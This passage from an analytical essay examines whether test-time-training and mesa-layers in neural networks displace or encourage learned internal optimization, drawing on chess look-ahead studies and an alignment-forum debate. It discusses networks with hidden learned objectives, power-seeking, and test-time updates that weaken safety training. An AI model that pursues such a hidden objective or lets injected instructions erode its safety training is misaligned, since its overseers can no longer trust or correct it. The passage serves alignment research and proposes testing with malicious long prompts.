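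The formula has no term for hard-coded optimization, but we can add one. If people supply an optimizer worth 6 bits in every situation, the totals for 100 situations become 16 and 24 bits, so the learned optimizer still adds 8. Hard-coded optimization removes the reason to learn another optimizer only if the extra bits are no longer worth having, for example because the task needs just 15, or if the two optimizers do the same job, so that the second adds little. This is probably why Hubinger and colleagues specify that the explicit optimization should be relevant to the task.

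TTT layers match the proposed arrangement closely, because people wrote the gradient descent and training supplies its targets. Training could still supply an objective that the designers didn't intend, but researchers know where to look for it.

The potential danger of such an objective depends on what the optimizer selects. Hubinger and colleagues mention Universal Planning Networks, a design for goal-directed agents in which built-in gradient descent performs the internal optimization. That optimizer searches for actions, so a mistake in a learned objective could lead directly to harmful conduct. The optimizer in a TTT layer selects settings of a memory, which makes its objective safer but makes the optimizer a poor substitute for planning. If a network would benefit from comparing possible plans, it would still benefit almost as much from comparing them once it had a better memory, and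 perhaps more, because it could store intermediate results.

Other pressures towards learned optimization don't depend on the memory layer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require a process resembling human judgment, including internal motives for preferring one decision to another, and that a network could reuse that process. A language model has to predict human writing whatever kind of memory it has.

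### Evidence on whether built-in optimizers displace learned ones

The most encouraging evidence comes from von Oswald and colleagues, whose 2023 work found learned optimization in Transformers. They designed the mesa-layer, the predecessor of MesaNet, to compute the least-squares fit in one step, where those Transformers had learned to approximate it over several layers. On sequences from simple linear systems, one mesa-layer predicted better than six layers of linear attention. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one mesa-layer also did better than ordinary Transformers with seven layers.

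A built-in optimizer can thus make a learned one unnecessary when both do the same job. But the comparison measured prediction error on synthetic tasks that least squares solves well, so it doesn't show whether a large language model with mesa-layers would learn less optimization of other kinds.

The same work also shows how training can determine the objective of an optimizer that people designed. In the trained Transformers, the first layer copied information about each token to the position of the next. This created the pairs of inputs and targets that later layers fitted. The internal optimization had no defined objective until this learned step was complete. In the two-layer network with a mesa-layer, the ordinary attention layer is well suited to building those pairs.

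Chess is a less encouraging case, and it closely resembles the example that Hubinger and colleagues chose. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a hard-coded tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. If built-in search removed the need for learned look-ahead, the network should have relied on rules of thumb about the current position.

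The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They then replaced the network's internal data for one square of the board with data from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely this made the network to choose the correct move. In a middle layer, replacing the data for the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

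Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of its attention weights to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal data with 92% accuracy.

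Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How it does this varies greatly with the position. This is closer to a learned search, although a network can represent several future moves without comparing them by an explicit score. Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected hard puzzles and don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

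So a hard-coded search around a network does not prevent the network from learning to look ahead. It's less clear whether the search reduced the pressure to do so, because neither study compares Leela with a similar network trained without a search. The search may even have increased the pressure, since programs of this type generally train the network to predict the moves that the search selects, and looking ahead is a good way to do that. A TTT layer is different because it sits inside the network and is already working while the outer loop trains everything around it, so the network never has to imitate the inner loop from outside.

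MesaNet, by von Oswald and colleagues, would allow a more direct test, because its number of solver steps determines how much explicit optimization each memory performs. Researchers could train models with zero, five and thirty steps and look for learned optimization in the other layers. If the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues is right, the models with more steps should have less of it. No one appears to have done this experiment. The search would need to be broad, since a model could stop learning to fit small predictive models and still learn to plan.

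### The dispute over the mesa-layer

Participants on an alignment forum argued about the mesa-layer soon after its publication. One had been complaining that research into the insides of neural networks mostly helps make AI more capable, and gave the mesa-layer as an example. Another replied that the layer might do more for alignment, because understanding and engineering this kind of optimization is better than having it "mysteriously emerge". The first participant called this a good point but didn't expect such layers to give people much control over what the network ends up optimizing for.

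The defender then conceded that the layer would not give this control by itself, because nobody yet knows how to characterize the ultimate goal of a whole system. The layer might still help in combination with other methods. The defender imagined a technique that eliminates power-seeking behaviour by removing the influence of certain training examples. If a model also learns from examples inside its own context, researchers may need to adapt the technique or edit that internal training set directly.

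TTT layers make this last idea fairly concrete, because their internal training set consists of keys and values that engineers can record. Suppose the memory in the contract example uses a dot-product loss and a step of 0.5. After storing both addresses, it returns (0.5, 0.5) for the tenant's name. Subtracting the first write leaves (0.5, 0), which is what it would return if it had never stored the old address. With squared error, the memory returns (0.5, 0.25), and subtracting the first write gives (0.5, −0.25), which is wrong because the second write had already corrected part of the first. An engineer would then have to rerun the later updates without the unwanted one. The network may also have carried the old address forward in other layers.

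This kind of control could be useful, for instance to keep text from an untrusted website out of the memory. But it doesn't address the sceptic's doubt, which was about the network's objectives rather than what it remembers. The two-network test supports that doubt, because engineers could edit the memories of networks A and B in the same way without finding out which one had the hidden objective.

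Another forum user went much further, claiming that building the mesa-layer's optimizer deliberately, instead of letting one form from the data, probably keeps the layer from enabling a machine to turn against people. This assumes that adding an engineered optimizer stops others from forming. The evidence from synthetic sequences gives that assumption some support for one narrow kind of optimization, but the chess network shows that learned look-ahead can develop alongside a hard-coded search.

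Safety researchers don't seem to have published an analysis of TTT layers that takes these questions further. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) finds that updating a language model's weights during use can weaken its safety training, but it studies updates to a finished model's own safety-trained weights rather than TTT layers.

Developers could start studying TTT layers in the order Hu recommends for studying memory: inspect the objective in the code, measure its gradient on real inputs, and then test the behaviour of interest directly. For safety, the last step means testing the behaviour of the whole model. Developers could give it long prompts that contain malicious instructions or gradual attempts at persuasion, and compare its answers when the fast weights update normally with its answers when they are frozen. Short prompts would be a poor test because the memory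 would have stored very little by the time the model answered.
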